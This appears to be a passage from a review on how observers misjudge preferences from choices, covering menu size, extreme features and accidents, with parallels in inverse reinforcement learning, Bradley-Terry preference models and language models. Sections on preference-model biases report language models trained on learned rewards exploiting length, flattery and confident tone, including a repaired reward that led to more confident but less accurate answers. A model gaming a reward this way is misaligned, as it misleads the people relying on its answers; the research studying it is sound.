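Yu and colleagues looked inside five small open models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, for signs that they represent coercion. They trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether the person in the story had acted voluntarily. In most of the middle and later layers, the classifiers did better than chance, by a margin that varied between models. The researchers then pushed the activity toward or away from the direction the classifiers associated with free action. In all five models, doing this at some intermediate layers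 raised or lowered the responsibility or blame the model assigned, as theories of human attribution predict. The effects were less consistent than those for intention and obligation. These models therefore seem to encode whether an act was free and to use that information when they assign blame. The study did not test whether they would also discount an assigned essay as evidence of the writer's attitude, or by how much. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same essay twice, described once as chosen and once as assigned.

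## Small menus: ignoring what else could have been chosen

A situation can also mislead an observer by giving the actor few options. A friend who picks chocolate in a shop with ten flavours of ice cream probably likes chocolate a good deal, but if the shop had only chocolate and pistachio, she may just dislike pistachio. An observer who overlooks the menu makes a mistake related to correspondence bias, because he attributes the choice to her taste when the shop's stock partly explains it.

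A simple case shows how much the menu matters. Suppose that the friend's liking for each flavour is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that she takes the flavour she likes best. The chance that all $n$ flavours fall below some level $x$ is $x^n$, so her average liking for the best one is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

That is 0.67 for two flavours, 0.86 for six and 0.91 for ten. Her risk of a disappointing ice cream falls faster than these values rise. The chance that even the best flavour is below the middle of her scale is 25 per cent with two flavours and under 2 per cent with six.

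*Set Size and Donation Behavior* found a similar pattern in charitable giving. Among donors who saw two organisations, 36.4 per cent gave to the cause they had rated most important, compared with 83.3 per cent of those who saw twenty. The researchers chose the organisations at random, so a donor who saw only two had a 36.2 per cent chance of seeing one from her favourite cause. Many of those who gave to other causes may therefore have had no way to give to the one they cared about most.

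### What observers predict

Hu, Moon and VanEpps (2026), in *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences*, tested whether observers allow for the size of the menu. They ran six experiments with 10,092 American adults and registered their plans in advance. A video from Chicago Booth, Beidi Hu's business school, describes the first experiment, the template for the rest. Participants read about ordering a side dish in a restaurant. The researchers randomly assigned them to choose a dish or observe someone else's choice, from a menu of either two dishes or six. Choosers then rated how much they liked their dish, and observers predicted how much the other person would like theirs.

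Choosers liked their dish more when they had picked it from six options rather than two, but observers' predictions changed much less with the size of the menu. *Choice Context Matters* (Misbach, 2026), a news article from Eric VanEpps's university, reports that observers treated a choice from two options much like a choice from six.

The choosers' own ratings show that observers misjudge them. Since the researchers assigned the roles at random, as in the quiz game, observers' predictions should on average rise as steeply with menu size as choosers' ratings do. In the ice-cream example, an observer who ignored menu size and always guessed 0.76 would be about 0.1 too high for two flavours and 0.1 too low for six.

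Hu and colleagues found that observers became more sensitive to the menu when they considered menus of several sizes together, when the other person was described as ranking the options instead of choosing one, and when observers recalled the number of options before making their prediction. Participants who considered several menus at once might simply have guessed what the researchers were interested in, but that explanation fits the ranking result less well, since that change only altered the description of what the chooser did.

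The pattern suggests that observers know menus matter but don't think of them when judging. Their judgments therefore conflict with their own beliefs, whereas readers of the assigned essays seemed to reason soundly from beliefs that might be wrong. Attention may also explain why the students in Jern and colleagues' study did so well with the candy cards, since comparing cards side by side is much like considering several menus at once.

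Hu suggests in the Chicago Booth video that this neglect could make politics look more polarised than it is. In a two-party system, a vote may express dislike of the other candidate, but observers may take it as a sign of strong support. This is plausible because, if the two options were random draws, a quarter of people would rate their pick below the middle of the scale. Real candidates are not random draws, though, and parties try to pick people their voters will like.

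The arithmetic also assumes that people find the option they like best. In *Menu Design Meets Market Design*, Caspari, Hild and colleagues (2026) had participants make fifteen choices among bundles of tasks that they would have to carry out, then unexpectedly let them reconsider each choice against an option they had rejected. Participants reversed about one choice in six. Almost one in five choices involved a bundle that was objectively worse than another. Breaking a large menu into a series of two-way choices did not help. Such mistakes should make menu size matter slightly less, but observers would still be wrong to ignore it. If one choice in six were a random pick, the difference in average liking between two options and six would shrink from 0.19 to 0.16.

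### Menus with one option

Earlier experiments found that even young children generally understand that taking the only available option doesn't show what someone prefers. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2022), in *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, suspected that children are less likely to understand this when everyone faces the same constraint. They told 133 children, aged 5 to 12, about Cody, a small girl whose teacher says she has to pick a toy. Cody can reach a circle toy on a short shelf but not a triangle toy on a tall one, and she takes the circle. They asked the children whether Cody likes the circle more than the triangle.

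Before this story, some children heard about two other girls who could reach both of their toys, while the rest heard about two girls who, like Cody, could reach only one. Children who had heard about free choices were less likely to conclude that Cody preferred the circle, especially if they were older. In another version of the story, the second toy was missing, and hearing about free choices made less difference to what children concluded. In both versions, the odds that a child mentioned the constraint when explaining her answer were about four times as high after hearing about free choices.

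The children knew which toys were available, since they answered a question about this correctly on 99 per cent of trials. The free choices seem only to have reminded them of it. Some of those who inferred a preference justified this by saying that the girl could have asked the teacher for help if she had really wanted the other toy. If a constraint is that easy to get around, accepting it is some evidence of preference, just as writing an assigned essay is some evidence of attitude when people can refuse.

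A later study makes this defence harder to apply in every case. In *Emphasizing others' persistence can promote unwarranted social inferences in children and adults*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2023) told 124 children and 135 college students similar stories, except that the toy out of reach was bigger and more colourful. Some participants first heard about two girls who struggled to get the better toy. Afterwards they were more likely to say that a girl who took the plain toy within reach preferred it. This happened even when both girls in the earlier stories failed, which showed how hard the better toy was to get. That result would not be expected if participants had simply learned that the constraint could be overcome. A further experiment with 120 adults found the effect when the last girl faced a different kind of obstacle. The researchers had not preregistered their analyses and describe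 the studies as exploratory.

### How the Boltzmann formula handles a menu

An IRL algorithm that uses the Boltzmann formula automatically accounts for the options a person didn't choose. The formula divides by a sum over every option in the choice set, so the same choice is stronger evidence of a preference when there were more alternatives.

Suppose the observer thinks the friend is equally likely to love chocolate, valuing it two units above every other flavour, or to value all flavours the same. With $\beta = 1$ and $n$ flavours on offer, a chocolate lover picks chocolate with probability $e^2/(e^2 + n - 1)$, and someone who is indifferent picks it with probability $1/n$. Bayes' rule then gives the last column below.

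| Flavours on offer | Average liking for the best one | Probability that she loves chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The formula also guards against a related mistake people make about repeated choices. According to ERIM's *The Commonness Fallacy*, the abstract of a research talk, people overestimate how often others will choose common but bland options, such as vanilla ice cream, over rarer and more exciting ones, such as tiramisu. People often choose common options only because restaurants often offer them. For example, a woman who eats out 100 times might find vanilla on every menu and tiramisu on only ten, and choose tiramisu on eight of those ten occasions. A system that only counts her desserts will find 92 vanillas and 8 tiramisus, and conclude that she prefers vanilla. One that uses the Boltzmann formula gets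 no evidence about her preference from the 90 menus with vanilla alone, and infers from the other ten that she prefers tiramisu.

All this depends on the algorithm having the right choice set. If the shop had two flavours but the algorithm assumes ten, it will estimate a 0.82 probability that the friend loves chocolate, when the evidence supports only 0.64.

### When the choice set is wrong

The record of a choice seldom shows what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that watches someone shop for peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one that holds more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes she compared the two and concludes she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer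 peanuts.

More shopping trips make the error worse. If the robot starts with even odds and updates as the observer did after Mia's apple, ten identical purchases raise its probability that she prefers the flashy packet to more than 0.9999. The probability should still be 0.5, because she never considered the alternative.

Freedman and colleagues sorted such mismatches by how the set of options the robot assumes relates to the human's real set, and by whether the human had access to the best option in either set. They left out cases where the human does something the robot assumed was impossible, because the robot can then detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

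They tested each class in four simulated grids, where a traveller must reach a goal in one corner and loses reward for touching lava and for taking time. A simulated human demonstrated the best path in her choice set, and the robot inferred how much she cared about avoiding lava and saving time. Regret measures how much true reward the robot lost by inferring her preferences from the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so negative regret means the wrong set led to more reward.

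| Class | Options the robot assumes | Human had access to the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the human's | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the human's, and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the human's, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the human's, and more | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the human's, and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often did not change what the robot did. The averages for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. When the best path is in both sets, the human demonstrates that path whichever set she has. Swapping the two sets therefore leaves the demonstration unchanged and only reverses which of the robot's two conclusions counts as correct. The robot gains after the swap whatever it lost before, so the gains and losses cancel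 if each arrangement is equally likely.

That is true on average over randomly drawn sets, so it is little reassurance to a designer whose robot always errs in the same direction.

The researchers also found that the robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many. In the ice-cream example, however, assuming too many flavours makes the observer overconfident, so the direction of the error evidently depends on what the options are as well as how many there are.

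In class B3, the robot can come to believe the opposite of the truth. Suppose a traveller who dislikes lava can choose only between a path with three squares of lava and one with four. She takes the path with three. The robot doesn't know about the path with four, and assumes she could have taken paths with one square or none, so it thinks she chose the path with the most lava. Suppose also that it began with even odds on whether each square of lava costs her a unit of reward or earns her one. With $\beta = 1$, a robot that knew her real options would be 73 per cent sure that she dislikes lava, but this one puts the probability at 4 per cent. In the experiments, regret in this class reached 24.7 in one case.

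Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely. The evidence that A2 itself helps is weak, because its average regret of −0.04 comes from 24 runs with a standard deviation of 0.49. The reason to assume a large set is therefore to avoid the extreme failures. It also wouldn't help the peanut shopper, because the robot's mistake was to include a packet she had not noticed.

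The researchers built a fifth grid to show a realistic version of that mistake. The simulated human considers only paths that end at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean "end". The robot treats the goal as one feature of the grid among several, so it also considers a path that ends elsewhere and avoids the lava. The human demonstrates a long path through some lava because it is the best one she has considered. The robot assumes that she considered the lava-free path and rejected it, and this one extra path in the assumed set is enough to give it a regret of 0.666. The researchers designed the grid and supplied the bias, so the example shows how such an error could happen but not how often it would.

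### When both options are poor

The problem of the voter with two bad candidates also affects preference models, even though the developer knows exactly which two answers the rater saw. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give a 73 per cent chance that the rater prefers the first answer, and so do scores of −8 and −9. A preference model can therefore learn from comparisons alone which answer is better, but not whether that answer is any good.

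This matters when a system generates many answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that such a system may return the least bad of many unacceptable answers. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled when the system generated 32 answers instead of one.

They propose giving raters the option of rejecting every answer. The probability of choosing answer $i$ becomes

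$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

where the 1 stands for rejection, which has a score of zero. A positive score now means that raters would sooner accept the answer than reject it. Suppose raters choose answer A 20 per cent of the time, choose answer B 10 per cent of the time and reject both 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary comparisons would show only that raters prefer A by two to one. With the extra option, A's score is $\log(0.2/0.7)$, or about −1.25, which marks it as unacceptable. A system that used such scores to decide when to withhold an answer let through 70 per cent fewer unacceptable ones. Rho and Lee note that an existing dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already had a label for cases where neither answer was valid, but its developers used the label only to remove those cases.

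Such cases are common. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, lets voters say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. About 17 per cent of the votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. So letting people reject both answers adds information that comparisons lack, but what people count as acceptable changes over time. Chen and colleagues could largely correct for this by using votes on other unchanged models from the same month as a reference.

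Menu size can also affect a preference model directly. Developers often generate $N$ answers, pick out the best and pair it with a rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a model learns from such pairs. In the simplest case, the rejected answer is a fresh random draw. If there are many possible answers, the learned score of one that beats a fraction $F$ of the others is then roughly

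$$r = (N-1)\log F + \text{constant}$$

This puts the answers in the right order for any $N$, but the gaps between them depend on $N$. Take an answer that beats 90 per cent of the others and one that beats half. With $N = 2$, the first leads by 0.59 points, which gives it a 64 per cent chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula. With $N = 10$, it leads by 5.3 points, for a chance of 99.5 per cent, although neither the answers nor the raters' tastes have changed. Anyone who takes the lead as a measure of how strongly people prefer the first answer overlooks the menu, much as the restaurant observers did. A larger lead also pushes the language model harder towards the higher-scoring answer in later training.

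### Language models and what else was available

A language model that reads about a choice has to work out from the text what the alternatives were and whether they matter. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this with two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred "12 Tenits over 11 Tanas", 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and so on. Since the currencies are worth the same, anyone would take the larger sum, so the choices show only that people do not value a Tana much more than a Tenit. In other sessions, they swapped the two names.

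The models then chose for themselves between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid out in either. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people had supposedly chosen, a fairly large effect of 0.72 standard deviations. The effect was about as large in a companion experiment where people took the smaller sum, such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which really would indicate a preference. In every session, GPT-4o wrote that people preferred one currency.

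However, the prompt's wording encouraged that reading. The researchers wrote that people "tend to treat them differently" and "were found to prefer" one sum to the other. A model that infers from this that people prefer Tenits may be relying on the researchers' description more than it is misreading the choices. A cleaner test would list the two sums on offer and state which one people took. The models' own choices are also only indirect evidence of how they infer other people's preferences. GPT-4o's success with the candy cards, some of which show someone taking a larger bag over a smaller one, suggests that it can account for the alternatives in some settings.

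A test with a closed restaurant is more convincing, because the prompt did not state any preference. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* tested GPT-4o on a scenario in which someone looks for lunch in a set of rooms with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. She can see only the Chinese restaurant at first, walks past it towards the Japanese one, finds that closed, and comes back to eat Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that she likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o had a description of the rooms, the information that restaurants sometimes close, and a record of what she could see at each step.

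GPT-4o had to assign probabilities to 20 possible descriptions of her tastes. When the researchers asked only for the probabilities, it gave the correct description 1.2 per cent, less than the 5 per cent an even spread would give. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 11.9 per cent. Two more elaborate prompting methods did worse, and increased the probability it gave to her preferring Chinese food, which is what she ended up eating.

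The researchers then had GPT-4o estimate only how likely each move was under each set of tastes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each set was. The right description now received a probability of 48.4 per cent. When the Japanese restaurant was open and she walked away from it, the same description received only 0.3 per cent, so the method did take account of what she could have chosen. In a second experiment with ten different routes and seven language models, this method was the only one that consistently did better than spreading the probability evenly.

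The inverse-planning method also helped with a less tidy problem, in which one colleague tries to work out another's favourite food from four meals. At three of them, illness, location or a lack of options kept the other colleague from eating what she liked. When asked directly, GPT-4o assigned a 62 per cent probability to a taste for plain or comforting food, and under 5 per cent to her real taste for Thai and Indian food. The method raised the probability of her real taste to 37 per cent.

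GPT-4o's direct answers thus show a neglect of alternatives resembling what Hu and colleagues found in people. The researchers gave it the relevant facts, but it did not use them well until the procedure made it consider what else could have been chosen. The procedure needs those facts, and a robot following a shopper would have to work out for itself which packets of peanuts she had noticed.

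## Extreme features: taking the most striking difference for the reason

Even an observer who knows all of a person's options has to work out what she liked about the one she chose. A woman who moves to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, gets warm winters, but she may also get a better job or live closer to her sister. Observers tend to assume that the most extreme feature of the chosen option, here probably the weather, mattered most to her. Barasz, Kim and Evangelidis (2019), in *I know why you voted for Trump*, call this the value-weight heuristic. Observers use a feature's value, such as how warm the city is, to infer its weight, which is how much the chooser cares about it.

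### Trump voters and Florida weather

Barasz and colleagues ran seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. Five days after the 2016 US presidential election, they asked 300 Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump voters about their own reasons for their vote and about other people's. According to Eurasia Review's account of the research, *Are We Perceiving More Polarization Than There Actually Is?*, Clinton voters tended to believe that Trump's immigration policy, which included a promised border wall and a ban on Muslims entering the country, had been important to his supporters. Trump voters put more weight on his economic policies, which were less extreme. Clinton voters who thought immigration had mattered more to Trump voters viewed those voters less favourably.

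In another study, the researchers asked more than 200 people about the weather in Fort Lauderdale and in Fort Worth, Texas, and how much it had mattered to an imaginary person who moved there. Participants who found a city's weather more extreme also thought it had mattered more. According to an article from Esade, Ioannis Evangelidis's business school, this held even after the researchers controlled for the city. Barasz and colleagues think this happens because an extreme feature makes observers feel they have learned more about the chooser.

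The weather study doesn't show that anyone guessed wrong, because the person they were asked about was imaginary and had no real reasons to check the guesses against. The result could also have another explanation, since someone who loves sunshine might both find Florida's weather more extreme and assume that other people would move for it. The election study does compare guesses with real choosers' reasons, but it covers only one unusual election. *Clinton voters inaccurately fixate on Trump's extreme positions* (Dolan, 2018) quotes Kate Barasz, who cautions that her team had no data on how often observers get this wrong, and that extreme features certainly do motivate some people.

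### Whether choosers know their own reasons

The election study also relies on Trump voters' own accounts of why they voted for him. Some may not have wanted to tell a researcher that they did so because of his proposed ban on Muslims, and others may not have known what influenced them.

Research on how well people know their own reasons is mixed. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found that people were often highly accurate about how they had made a choice, and more accurate than well-informed observers. This supports using the reasons choosers give as the standard. But *Parental rights or parental wrongs* found an average correlation of only 0.40 between how important parents said various features of a school were and the weights revealed by their choices between schools.

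Other evidence suggests that Clinton voters had some basis for linking support for Trump to immigration. The Voter Study Group's *The Five Types of Trump Voters* (2017) lists four subjects on which Trump voters differed most clearly from everyone else: Hillary Clinton, the economy, illegal immigration and Muslim immigration. A vote for Trump was therefore evidence about someone's views on immigration, but it didn't show that immigration was their main reason for supporting him. The same analysis sorted his voters into five groups with very different opinions. Some had voted mainly against Clinton, and some may have chosen Trump despite his immigration policy.

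### Dividing the credit after one choice

A preference model also has to estimate how much each feature of the chosen option contributed to the choice. The simplest preference models do this much as Barasz and colleagues' participants did.

Suppose that the reward of an option is a weighted sum of its features. Let $\delta_i$ be the chosen option's lead over the rejected one on feature $i$, and $w_i$ the weight the chooser gives that feature. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the choice a probability of $\sigma(\sum_i w_i\delta_i)$. Suppose also that the model starts with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior for every weight, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The most probable weights after one choice are the ones that maximise

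$$\log \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big) - \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which gives

$$\hat w_i = \tau^2(1-\hat p)\,\delta_i$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice the person made. The factor in front of $\delta_i$ is the same for all features, so each feature's estimated weight is proportional to its lead. If Fort Lauderdale beats the woman's old city by 5 on warmth and by 1 on pay, and $\tau = 1$, the estimated weights are 0.45 for warmth and 0.09 for pay.

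Engineers build in the prior whenever they penalise large weights to stop a model from overfitting, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also treats reward learning as fitting weights to the differences between two answers, where some features matter to people and others merely occur alongside those that do.

This division of credit is the correct Bayesian answer if people's weights vary as the prior assumes. Nobody knows in advance whether the woman cares more about warmth or pay, but warmth could have affected her choice five times as much. If she always picks the option with the higher total, her move implies a 94 per cent probability that she likes warmth, but only a 56 per cent probability that she likes better pay. The remaining 6 per cent for warmth is the chance that she dislikes the heat and moved to Florida despite it.

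An observer who knows more about people should start with a different prior. If weights for feature $i$ have mean $m_i$ and variance $\tau_i^2$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat w_i = m_i + \tau_i^2(1-\hat p)\,\delta_i$$

Suppose the means are still zero, but the weight people give to pay has a standard deviation of 3, while the weight they give to warmth has a standard deviation of 1. Pay now gets 9 units of credit and warmth gets 5, even though the two cities differ less on pay. What we can infer about Trump voters also depends on how much voters differ in what they want from immigration and economic policy. If most people dislike a policy, its $m_i$ is negative, which makes it more likely that a supporter chose the candidate despite that policy.

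The formula also uses the difference between the two options, whereas Barasz and colleagues describe observers who look at the value of the chosen one. The two methods give different results when both options are extreme. If the woman moved from Miami, just down the coast, the weather hardly changed and should get almost no credit for her move. Esade's account suggests that observers thought the extreme feature mattered about as much whatever they knew about the chooser's other options. If so, they made the same mistake as the restaurant observers in Hu and colleagues' experiments, who paid too little attention to the alternatives.

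### The choice of units

The designer's choice of units can change how much credit each feature gets, even though the woman's reasons stay the same. Suppose Fort Lauderdale is 10 degrees Celsius warmer than her old city and she earns 10 thousand dollars more there. Both differences are 10, so warmth and pay get equal credit. In Fahrenheit, the city is 18 degrees warmer. Each degree then gets 1.8 times the weight of a thousand dollars, and there are 18 degrees, so warmth accounts for 3.2 times as much of the city's lead as pay does. If the designer records pay in single dollars instead, pay gets nearly all the credit.

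The contradiction comes from keeping the same prior when the units change. Someone who gives a weight of 1.8 to each degree Celsius gives a weight of 1 to each degree Fahrenheit, so the prior for Fahrenheit should be narrower. With that adjustment, the conclusion is the same with either thermometer.

A common remedy is to put every feature on the same range. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, for example, scales each one from 0 to 1. This removes the arbitrary units, but it assumes that people care roughly equally, on average, about going from the worst to the best on each feature. Florida's weather is near the top of its range, so it will still get a lot of the credit. The designer of a large preference model can't easily choose the units, because the features are numbers inside a neural network, and training sets their scale.

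### What more choices can correct

When the model sees several choices, their contributions add up:

$$\hat w_i = \tau^2\sum_t (1-\hat p_t)\,\delta_{t,i}$$

Here $t$ indexes the choices. Suppose a rater cares only about how thorough an answer is. In her first comparison, she picks an answer that is 1 unit more thorough and 5 units longer than the other. The table shows what the model infers from this choice and from two possible continuations, with $\tau = 1$.

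| Choices the model has seen | Weight on length | Weight on thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| One: the chosen answer is 5 longer and 1 more thorough | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Ten like the first | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| The first, then one where the chosen answer is 5 shorter and 1 more thorough | 0.00 | 0.67 |

A single well-chosen comparison is therefore more informative than nine repetitions. In the second row, length still gets five times the credit, and it would even after a million such choices, because none of them separates the two features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives a similar example in which an object's size and colour always vary together. The person chooses by size, but a model that uses only colour predicts every choice correctly.

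If two features are closely but not perfectly correlated, more data will eventually separate their effects. With a correlation of 0.9, it takes roughly five times as many choices to estimate a weight as precisely as with uncorrelated features.

Dividing the credit wrongly does no harm as long as longer answers are also more thorough. It can do harm when developers train a language model to score highly, because the model can produce answers that are long without being thorough. With the weights in the table's second row, an answer that is 2 units longer and 3 units less thorough than another scores about 1.1 points higher, even though the rater would prefer the other answer.

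### What preference models give credit for

Length is the classic example of an incidental feature that preference models reward. Prasann Singhal and colleagues documented the link between length and learned rewards in 2024. Later work has shown that learned rewards are linked to other features too, and that the link can reverse.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as a plain account of the benefits of exercise and one full of medical terms. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was compared with those of preference models. The models disagreed with the majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness.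 On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a preference model's choices and at −0.12 with people's.

The researchers then looked at 2,500 comparisons from these models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human raters had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, and when only one used list formatting, they had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The training data therefore gave some basis for favouring both features, although the raters may have liked the answers for other qualities that accompanied those features.

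A 54.4 per cent preference corresponds to a lead of only 0.18 points under the Bradley-Terry formula, but in this kind of test that lead decides every pair of answers that differ in nothing else. The test therefore shows which features can change a model's choice better than it shows how heavily the model weighs them.

Newer preference models sometimes make the opposite mistake and penalise length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five models school mathematics questions with a wrong answer and two correct ones, one concise (about 171 words) and one padded (about 477). A model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether it was concise or padded. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually preferred it when it was padded. Several newer models penalised the padding,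 and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard preference models gave much lower scores to longer mathematical answers.

Besides the problem with length, Fein and colleagues found that the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

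Tests may miss some of this because the test data contain the same patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a widely used benchmark for preference models, for simple properties that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. In the part that tests whether answers stay focused, nine of the ten properties most typical of rejected answers had nothing to do with their wording, and most of these nine concerned length or formatting. A preference model could therefore do fairly well on that part by penalising long answers, even if it can't tell when an answer goes off topic.

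These findings show that preference models give some features more weight than people did, including features people didn't care about. They don't show that a feature got more weight because the answers differed more on it, as the derivation predicts for a simple model. To test that, researchers would have to train several models on sets of comparisons that differ only in how much longer the chosen answers are than the rejected ones.

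### Why removing one bias can feed another

Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons to break the accidental link. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the models to keep ranking the original winner higher. Overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery and from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for list formatting. The answer with the added feature always loses, so the models learn to penalise the feature when they should ignore it, which may explain these increases.

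Fein and colleagues instead removed the part of a model's internal activity that tracked length. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Across all five models, average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

A benchmark score isn't enough to show whether such a repair worked, though. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to score highly on a preference model, and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also sounded more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the length penalty, so the penalty caused these side effects.

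In the linear formula, if length, confidence and thoroughness rise together in the training data, all three get credit. Removing the credit for length leaves the undeserved credit for confidence, so a language model that can no longer gain points by writing more can still gain them by sounding sure.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a real repair from one that moves the problem to another feature. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set, because the trained language model will write answers unlike those in the set. Among 30 published methods for reducing such biases, they found none whose evaluation could rule out that the problem had moved. They recommend checking the answers a language model writes after training on the repaired reward, and measuring confidence and flattery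 as well as length.

### Giving the model a short list of reasons

Wojtowicz and colleagues try to prevent irrelevant features from being mistaken for reasons. In their method, a language model reads pairs of options, such as films, and writes down reasons why someone might choose either one. It condenses these reasons into a few named dimensions, such as emotional depth, action and humour for films, or privacy and social harmony for moral dilemmas. It then compares pairs of options on each dimension, for instance by judging which of two films has more emotional depth, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these judgments into scores.

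In the last step, a separate model represents each option as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the method finds, for each dimension, the direction in this space that best predicts the options' scores. A preference model trained on someone's choices uses only differences along these directions. It can't attribute a student's choice of Brown to its place in the alphabet unless someone listed that as a reason for choosing a university.

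The researchers tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. In the dilemmas, they chose the action that was more ethical or understandable, and in the film task, they chose the film they would rather watch right now. The researchers then predicted each choice from that person's other choices. About a third of the participants only made choices. After each choice, the rest also saw three statements about what it suggested, such as that they love emotional films. Some participants could keep or remove each statement, and others could change it to one of five levels between "skip" and "love". These corrections move the starting point of the estimate, $m_i$ in the earlier formula, from zero towards what the person said.

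| Change to the preference model | Gain for moral dilemmas | Gain for films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding statements that people kept or removed | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding statements that people changed to another level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The last two rows show gains over the named dimensions without corrections. All the gains are statistically reliable except the −0.7, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

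Random directions are an easy baseline to beat. The researchers also tried the ten directions along which the options differ most, found by a standard technique called principal component analysis, which doesn't need a language model. The named dimensions predicted moral judgements better than those ten directions did, but predicted film choices only about as well. For films, the method's main advantage is therefore that people can read and correct the dimensions.

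The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. This fits the formula, in which the starting point counts for less as choices accumulate. In both experiments and with both kinds of correction, participants preferred the summaries of their tastes that took their corrections into account. This was true even of the film-goers who kept or removed statements, whose corrections did not improve the predictions. People's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it describes their preferences correctly.

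Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived fifteen dimensions for describing language models' answers, including conciseness, structure and depth. These captured only 6 per cent of the variation among the answers, compared with about 15 per cent for films and dilemmas. The researchers did not test these dimensions on people's choices.

The method still gives extreme features an advantage. Within the ten dimensions, the model assigns credit according to the size of the difference, as before. The three statements a person sees also cover the dimensions on which the two options differ most, relative to each dimension's largest value. Someone who picked a film for a small difference in humour might see only statements about action, suspense and emotional depth. She could reject all three but could not mention the humour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* proposes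 asking people for a short reason in their own words, which would let her mention it.

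## Accidents and habits: seeing a goal where there was none

The woman who moved to Fort Lauderdale had some reason for going there, even if observers picked the wrong one. A lot of behaviour has no such reason. People knock over glasses, cause damage they didn't intend, and set off out of habit for an office where they no longer work. An observer who asks what they wanted is likely to come up with an answer anyway.

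### Hasty judgments about accidents

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people assume by default that every act is intentional. Participants read sentences describing acts that could be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire", and decided which reading fitted better. The half who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts to be intentional. According to Shortcogs, a website about cognitive biases, Laurent Bègue and colleagues found a similar effect in 2010 among people who had been drinking. Haste and alcohol both make it harder to override a first impression, so these findings suggest that people initially see an act as deliberate.

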